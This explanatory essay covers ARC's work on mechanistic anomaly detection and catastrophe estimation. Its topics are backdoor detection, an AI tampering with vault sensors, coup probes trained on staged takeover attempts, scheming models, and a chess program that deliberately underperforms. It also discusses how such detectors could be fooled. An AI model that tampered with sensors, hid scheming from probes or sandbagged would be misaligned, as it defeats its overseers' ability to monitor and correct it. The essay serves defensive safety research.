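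This makes the voting method less promising. It avoids the trigger by training new models on random samples, but if ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, it could do so again. ARC observed that other ways of replacing a strange function with a more normal one might not help either, because they may favour deceptive models. Planning to achieve a goal is a general strategy, and a method that selects for simple, general strategies could select it over honest behaviour. A mechanistic defence might do better if it could find the step where the model infers that it is in training.

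The game also leaves out much of what makes the original problem hard. Every input comes from D, including the trigger, so there is no distribution shift, and a detector never has to avoid flagging something new but harmless, such as a new drill. An input is anomalous because the model's output on it differs from the reference function's, whatever mechanism produced that output. But in the vault example, the predictor may correctly forecast what a tampered camera will show, and its output then matches that of a correct reference function.

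### Can distinct mechanisms always be told apart?

Writing for ARC in December 2022, Christiano asked a question closer to the vault case. If two clearly distinct mechanisms can make a model give the same output, is there always an efficient way to tell which one was responsible? ARC's main plan at the time was to show that such a way always exists, and that sensor tampering always counts as a distinct mechanism.

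Some examples suggest that exactly defined anomalies can be detected. The determinant of a 2 × 2 table of numbers is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other. It can be zero because each product contains a zero, or because two nonzero products happen to be equal, such as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4. Replacing every nonzero number with a new random one and recalculating can distinguish the two cases. The determinant stays at zero in the first case but almost certainly changes in the second.

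The hardest case Christiano knew of was the Fermat test, which accepts a number n if aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. It accepts Carmichael numbers such as 561 as well as primes.

Fermat's little theorem explains why 561 passes. If p is prime and doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. For 561, whose prime factors are 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 or 16, and 560 is a multiple of each. So if none of the primes divides a,

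- a⁵⁶⁰ = (a²)²⁸⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3;
- a⁵⁶⁰ = (a¹⁰)⁵⁶ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11;
- a⁵⁶⁰ = (a¹⁶)³⁵ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 17.

So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. (If one of the primes divides a, then a⁵⁶¹ and a both leave remainder 0 when divided by that prime, so 561 still passes.) The test in effect checks for signs of a number's factors, and it finds none for 561.

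### How a second test exposes 561

The Rabin–Miller test adds another check. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and n − 1. So when aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1, the test halves the exponent and checks whether the new remainder is 1 or n − 1, as it must be if n is prime. If it is 1 and the exponent is still even, the test halves the exponent again.

For 561 with a = 2:

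| Power of 2 | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |

The square of 67 is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561. But 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime. The calculation also gives its factors. Since 67² − 1 = 66 × 68, 561 divides the product 66 × 68 but neither 66 nor 68 alone, and it shares the factor 33 with 66 and the factor 17 with 68. A prime such as 13 passes the test, because 2¹² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 13 and 2⁶ = 64 leaves remainder 12, which is 13 − 1.

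### Why primes resemble sensors

Christiano's concern was a world in which people have the Fermat test but no better one.

| Numbers | Sensors |
|---|---|
| The number passes the Fermat test | The model predicts that the sensors will show smiling people |
| The number is prime | The people are happy |
| The number is a Carmichael number | Someone has tampered with the sensors |

Carmichael numbers are rare, so they do little harm unless someone searches for a number that passes the test and has some further property. Suppose the searcher wants a prime whose digits add up to 12. No such prime exists, because 3 divides any number with that digit sum. But a search for the smallest number with that digit sum that passes the Fermat test for every a will return 561, a Carmichael number. Similarly, a system that searches for actions with good-looking results may tamper with the sensors if that is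 easier than doing the real task.

In this situation, the predictor wouldn't "know" whether the people were really happy, so it couldn't report this even if it were honest. Christiano found this very strange. He thought people might refuse to call it an alignment failure, but the AI system would still be competently disempowering humanity.

The Rabin–Miller test quickly distinguishes primes from Carmichael numbers, so the example is not a true counterexample. However, a fast test may exist without anyone being able to find it. People knew the Fermat test long before they had a good test for primes, which came only in the 1970s. Nobody has an automatic way to turn the Fermat test into a stronger one, and Christiano thought such a method would be remarkable, since it would have to rediscover a fact about primes without using number theory.

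In a comment on the post, Joe Benton distinguished two questions. The first is whether some efficient algorithm can tell which mechanism a model used on a given input. The second is whether an efficient algorithm can take any model and produce such a detector for it. In the primes example, the answer to the first question is yes, but the owners of a vault need something closer to the algorithm in the second.

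### Odds of about one in five

Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim has some support, since it would be odd for a hidden structure to affect a circuit's behaviour without being detectable, and he knew of no case where this happens. But a claim about every possible circuit would have consequences throughout mathematics, and few such claims are true. Primality tests also weaken the intuition behind the claim, because they can show that a number is composite without finding its factors.

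The failure to find a counterexample is weak evidence for the claim, partly because "distinct mechanisms" has no definition, so a defender can dismiss any awkward pair as not really distinct. Christiano considered looking for a precise sense in which primes and Carmichael numbers share a mechanism while tampering does not. He thought an exact statement would make a counterexample easier to find, if one exists, and that few people could work on the question without such a statement.

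If the claim is false for tampering, people could have perfect labels for arbitrarily complex situations and still be unable to train a model to recognise tampering, as Christiano pointed out in ARC's companion post on explaining model behaviours. Interpretability would also fail, because there would be no efficient test to find.

He outlined three fallback options:

- **Make tampering harder than the real task.** People and AI systems could build many redundant sensors and search for ways to fool them. But a successful robot rebellion could rewrite whatever the sensors had recorded. Christiano also disliked the idea of a world in which the most capable AI systems would tamper if they could and only physical force stopped them.
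- **Make accidental tampering very unlikely.** If random or merely competent actions can't fool the sensors, then a system that proposes tampering must be aiming at it. The part that proposes actions might then distinguish tampering from honest work even if the predictor can't. Christiano saw this last step as the main obstacle, because that part might also find successful plans without making the distinction.
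- **Check that the AI system knows what is going on.** Being prime is more like a raw fact than a process with parts. A model with a detailed understanding of how people and cameras work may therefore never be in the position of the Fermat test. This approach needs a formal definition of "knowledge", which is also missing.

### Watching the model being built

Obfuscation can make a detector hard to find even though it exists. For example, someone could scramble a circuit that outputs 1 if A or B is true. An efficient detector exists, because anyone with the key can unscramble the circuit and check which of the two was true, but someone who has only the scrambled circuit may be unable to find that detector. Christiano hoped that, in general, finding the detector would be no harder than finding the model. He didn't count obfuscation as a counterexample, because whoever produced the scrambled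 circuit must have had the key.

In the backdoor game, too, a defender could easily detect the trigger with the secret key that the attacker uses in the cryptographic proof. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggested studying versions of the game in which the defender learns how the function was made, for instance by seeing the attacker's computations. Developers are in a similar position to that defender, since they can record their own models' training data and every change to the weights.

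By 2026 this had become central to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan. Winer wrote for ARC that most cryptographers believe any algorithm can be obfuscated, including one inside a neural network. If a model's weights were obfuscated this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record each new structure as it enters the weights. Winer said ARC believes this is necessary for any probe that has to withstand an adversary.

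Christiano had earlier suggested that this might be feasible because training changes a model in small steps, so an explanation of the model at one step may need only a small addition to explain it at the next. He called this plausible and knew of no clear counterexample, but he had no proof. ARC now applies the idea mainly to estimating how often a model will fail catastrophically. Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan, and says ARC has mostly set it aside while it works out why models get a low loss at all.

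## Is finding a definition the largest part of the problem?

Jenner and colleagues called finding a definition arguably the biggest part of the problem. They could have meant that it is harder than any other part, or that nobody can finish or even check the rest of the work without a definition. The second reading is easier to defend.

### Nothing to prove and little to score

A theorem about detectors needs an exact set of cases that the detector should flag. The backdoor game has such a set, so researchers could prove when a defence succeeds and when it must fail. Nobody can prove either for the vault, because nobody has defined exactly which cases are anomalous.

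Proposals are also hard to refute. Ramana Kumar made this complaint about the plan to use explanations to detect a stolen diamond. A counterexample would need a predictor that correctly predicts that the diamond will look safe and "knows" that it is unsafe, while the usual explanation of its prediction still applies. Kumar thought the last two conditions contradict each other, because a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe is not predicting the picture for the usual reason. If so, no counterexample is possible. He suspected that the plan merely defined what the predictor knows by which explanations fit its outputs.

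The objection is weaker against a definition that someone can compute, because people can see when it goes wrong. For example, the correlation score in functional attribution could flag a harmless drill. But people would call this a mistake only because they already think the drill is normal, and someone who thought the drill was anomalous could call it a success.

Experimenters who plant anomalies know which cases are anomalous. With other examples, the lack of a definition soon becomes a problem, as an exchange in the comments on the 2024 post shows. An automated search can find odd strings of text that make a language model give a chosen answer. A reader suggested finding a string that makes the model answer 170 to any arithmetic problem, then including it in a prompt that asks for 78 + 92. The answer would still be correct, but the model would presumably reach it by a different computation.

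The reply agreed that this seems to be a different reason, since the answer no longer depends on the sum. But when the answer is right, it might be hard to know how far the unusual mechanism is present, because the model could also be adding the numbers. If the model answers 170 to 12 + 30, the string clearly caused the answer. The labels are most reliable in cases like this, but such cases may also be much easier to detect, so a detector is least needed for them.

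A definition alone would not be enough to detect anomalous mechanisms. People knew exactly what a prime number was long before they had a good test for one, and an efficient defender can fail to detect a backdoor in a circuit even though "backdoored" is exactly defined for circuits.

### Harder benchmarks first

In the meantime, Jenner and colleagues proposed building a series of benchmarks, each somewhat harder than the last. Benchmarks have often helped machine learning progress. Researchers who study backdoors or adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) could contribute even if they don't worry about AI takeover. If theory later produced a practical algorithm, researchers could test it on these benchmarks and compare it with strong existing methods.

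They conceded that any benchmark with known answers might be a bad proxy for realistic cases, and that it might be hard to tell whether it was. Researchers could also end up tuning their methods to a benchmark's flaws. They proposed building many benchmarks, each isolating one difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. They also suggested making the tests harder than reality, for instance by training models to evade the detectors.

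No detector has yet succeeded on even all ten quirky-model tasks with both language models. Using many benchmarks protects against a method that suits one of them by luck, but not against a flaw they all share. In a backdoored model, training has explicitly taught the bad behaviour, whereas a scheming model might behave badly for the first time when it matters.

That difference can change which method looks best. Retraining a model on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, as the 2024 post points out, but it makes little sense against a schemer, because the trusted data are its normal training data. A benchmark made of backdoors could rank this method highly.

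Jenner and colleagues suggested some closer substitutes, including cases where a rule of thumb that worked in training stops working. Suppose a model has learnt to recognise cows partly by the grass around them. It may misclassify a photo of a cow on a beach while using the same rule as always. Whether a detector should flag the photo depends on whether a failed rule counts as a new mechanism, so the person building the benchmark still has to make a choice that a definition would settle.

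### Does ordinary outlier detection need a definition?

Statisticians have never agreed on an exact definition of an outlier. A common informal description is an observation so unlike the others that one suspects a different process produced it, which is no clearer than "unusual internal reason". Factories and banks still use outlier detectors every day, so perhaps mechanistic detectors can also be useful without an exact definition.

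Banks can choose between fraud detectors without defining "outlier" because they later learn which payments were fraudulent. Suppose two detectors each flag 100 of a day's payments, and over the next month customers report that 30 of the day's payments were fraudulent. If the first detector flagged 24 of those 30 and the second flagged only 9, the bank can choose the first. A factory can similarly test some of the widgets its detector accepted.

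The owners of the vault get only part of this feedback. They can investigate the cases a detector flags, and may learn that most involved a harmless new drill. But when the detector misses successful tampering, the cameras still show a diamond and nobody complains. The owners can therefore estimate how many flags are false alarms, but not how many anomalies the detector has missed. Even estimating false alarms requires people to judge the flagged cases, which they may be unable to do if the system is far more capable than they are.

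If a detector misses an attack by a deceptive model, the attack may become obvious, but perhaps too late for anyone to improve the detector. The comparison with banks is better for small acts of sabotage that are discovered later, since each gives the owners another labeled example.

Ordinary outlier detection and mechanistic anomaly detection also differ in what they measure. A factory records a widget's width because a widget of the wrong width won't fit, but nobody chose a network's activations for their relevance to tampering, so there is less reason to expect outliers among them to be the cases that matter. Fraudsters also change their methods to avoid detection, so the presence of an opponent is not the main difference. People doing ordinary outlier detection can manage without a definition when they have feedback about outcomes, but that feedback gives them labels for anomalies.

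### Labels from failed and staged attacks

Owners might still get some labels before an attack succeeds. Jenner and colleagues mention failed tampering, a small number of real anomalies, and fake anomalies as possible sources. For example, a builder can use fake anomalies to train a coup probe, which distinguishes staged attempts to seize power from ordinary work.

A few labels can remove a lot of ambiguity. In the vault example, there were four ways to label the drill and screen cases if each group had to have a single label. A person can choose between all four by examining one drill case and one screen case. The person has to judge those two cases correctly but doesn't need a general rule to do so, and the detector can apply the judgements to the other 98.

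Researchers hope such labels will also work for attacks nobody has seen, but results so far are mixed. Redwood's probe, trained on partial tampering, sometimes also recognised complete tampering. But in the experiments on unfamiliar images, features chosen for one kind of image could make other kinds harder to detect.

Another weakness of staged examples is that they differ from ordinary work in more than one way. Suppose a probe can read two features from a model's activations. One is active when the situation appears to offer the model a chance to take over, and the other when the situation looks like an exercise.

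| Case | Sees a chance to take over | Looks like an exercise | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | No | No | Normal |
| Harmless exercise | No | Yes | Normal |
| Staged attack | Yes | Yes | Anomalous |
| Real attack | Yes | No | None available |

If the builder trains the probe only on ordinary work and staged attacks, it may rely only on whether a case looks like an exercise and miss every real attack. Adding harmless exercises to the training data rules this out. But two rules still fit all the labels. One flags every case where the model detects a chance to take over, and the other flags only those that also look like exercises. The second rule misses real attacks, and only a labelled real attack would rule it out.

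The builder may still be lucky, because a learner that places its boundary as far as possible from all the labelled examples would choose the first rule here. But in a real network, thousands of features might distinguish staged attacks from ordinary work, and the builder would not know in advance which ones a real attack shares.

A builder can test for this weakness by holding back one whole kind of staged attack, training the probe on the others, and checking whether it detects the kind held back. This is a harder test than holding back random examples of the kinds the probe was trained on. It still can't show whether the probe would detect an attack that wasn't staged.

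The 2024 post describes specialised methods of this kind as promising. It argues for starting with generic detectors because this builds an understanding of what works and provides a baseline for the specialised methods, but it says that working on particular applications might be better overall. If so, someone could build a useful detector of sensor tampering without a general definition of an anomalous mechanism, although people would still have to decide which examples count as tampering.

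### What if nobody can find the explanations?

ARC has long regarded finding explanations as the main risk. It had some intuition about why the other two challenges in its 2022 plan, defining explanations and checking cases against them, should be possible, and expected significant progress within six months. It had no simple story about why finding explanations should be feasible.

That forecast looks optimistic for checking cases, which by Winer's account nobody had made precise by 2026. But Christiano still gives priority to finding explanations. According to *Returning to ARC*, ARC's plan depends mainly on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding good explanations of a neural network's behaviour is feasible, and he gives this less than even odds.

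The second bet is that explaining a pattern doesn't take much more work than discovering it. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and, by Christiano's account, have reliably been able to explain them the same way. Training finds far more complicated patterns by adjusting weights automatically. ARC hopes that a similar automatic search could find the explanations without much more computation than training used. If explanations become disproportionately harder to find as models grow, an exact definition of "the same reason" will be of little use for large models, because there will be no explanation to apply it to.

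ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. In the discussion below the announcement, ARC's side says it has yet to reach the milestone of succeeding on AlgZoo, a collection of very small models. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, but thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

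A defender of the 2024 claim could reply that ARC can measure its failure only because it has made part of the problem precise. The matching sampling principle gives the search a target, but it doesn't determine when an explanation covers a new output. An explanation could predict how often a diamond will appear on camera without giving a rule for deciding whether today's picture counts as normal. In 2023, Filan described ARC's work on heuristic reasoning as an attempt that ARC hoped would make a mathematical definition of mechanistic anomalies possible. On that view, the definition comes from the theory of explanations, so it doesn't have to be finished first.

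The former ARC researcher who raised the nanobot case wrote that the lack of any idea what the planned algorithms would look like troubled him more than any of the theoretical obstacles he discussed. Most of his posts, which ARC recommends to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans, concern those obstacles.

The missing definition of "anomalous" can't explain all of his complaint, which also covered ARC's work on estimating the probability of rare events. That task can be exact. If one program defines the inputs and another defines the catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is a definite number, but nobody knew how to estimate it for a large trained network.

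An ARC researcher replied that the main value of the work was an intermediate goal, a theory of heuristic arguments developed enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. Anomaly detection and estimating rare events were ways to test and refine that theory, the researcher said, and ARC might revise its plans for both. The researcher agreed that false positives in anomaly detection were among the most serious objections.

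By 2026, ARC had a clearer idea of the tool it wants, but not of how to build it for trained networks. It imagines a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation, and m is the amount of computing allowed. For a network with random weights, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion weights, π should have roughly a trillion parameters, and the same π should help to answer typical questions about the network. If no training method can produce such a π, the plan fails whether or not anyone has defined an anomaly.

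### Estimating a catastrophe instead

ARC's present plan can avoid asking whether an output had an unusual cause. Winer, in his account for the Alignment Research Center, describes a pipeline in which developers:

1. monitor training and record each structure as the model acquires it;
2. turn these structures into advice for an estimator;
3. use the estimator, with a description of the inputs, to estimate the probability of a catastrophe;
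4. train the model until that estimate is acceptably small.

The catastrophe could be a coup, or something less direct, such as sabotaging the training of a newer model that then attempts one. Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient. He thought it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (scoring well on the training objective by unintended means) if it worked.

Unlike ordinary testing, this approach doesn't require developers to wait until they see a catastrophe. For example, suppose a model receives a single number, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and fails catastrophically if the number is above 4. The true mean is 0, so the probability of failure is about one in 32,000. With 1,000 sample inputs, there is a 97% chance of seeing no failure. But the same samples can be used to estimate the mean to within about 0.03.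 Someone who has worked out from the weights that the model fails above 4 can then calculate the probability of failure, typically with an error of about 13%.

This calculation needs an exact description of the inputs. If one input in 10,000 came from another source and also caused a failure, the true probability would be about four times as high as the calculated one, and 1,000 samples would probably include no such input. Real inputs, such as the questions people will ask a future chatbot, don't follow a known bell curve. ARC would have to learn their distribution from examples, using prior assumptions about its shape. Winer wrote that ARC had spent very little time on this problem, although it had recently become a series of bounded technical questions.

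The plan also requires separating facts about the inputs, which the estimator may learn from data, from facts about the model's computation, which it has to explain. ARC used to expect that an estimator would accept some facts about the computation without explanation, such as that a queen is worth nine pawns in chess. The danger was that it might also accept "the model tells the truth" without explanation. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens inside a computation and take only facts about the data as given.

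Among those facts, it favours simple ones. A few parameters can represent the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but "this model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC hopes favouring simple facts will stop an estimator from treating good behaviour as a fact about the world that needs no explanation. The distinction still needs work, but it is easier to test than a disputed judgement about whether a drill is normal, because a mistake in it could lead to a wrong prediction.

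Developers also need an exact definition of the catastrophe. More generally, the Alignment Research Center wants a mathematical function, however slow, that scores how good a model's outputs are, or perhaps whole states of the world. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. The function has to distinguish actions that make the world better from actions that only make the user think so, and Winer notes that anomaly detection would be valuable for this. Anomaly detection might therefore turn out to be the best way to supply this required function, even though it is itself an optional part of the agenda.

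One reader of *Returning to ARC* doubted that a complete explanation of a model could supply such a function. Whether an employee has followed a manager's intentions depends partly on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and what changed afterwards. Much of this is not in the employee's head, and even a full account of the employee's reasoning would not show which differences the manager cares about.

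ARC's answer is to ask the estimator questions that don't mention motives. For a chess program, the question could be how likely it is to win from a given position. If the program has decided not to play well, the estimate should fall, even though the estimator would never report that the program wasn't trying. For a more powerful system, the question could be how likely it is that an investigation of an incident would find something horribly wrong. That probability should jump when a takeover attempt begins, even if everything still looks normal.

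This fails if the takeover is good enough to fool the investigators too. One could ask instead what a large investigation would find if people shut down all the AI systems at the most revealing moment. ARC's side thought that reliable answers to such questions would give people most of what they want, but admitted they would be far from foolproof. It also conceded that researchers will eventually have to find a way to refer to the causes of what people observe, not only to the observations.
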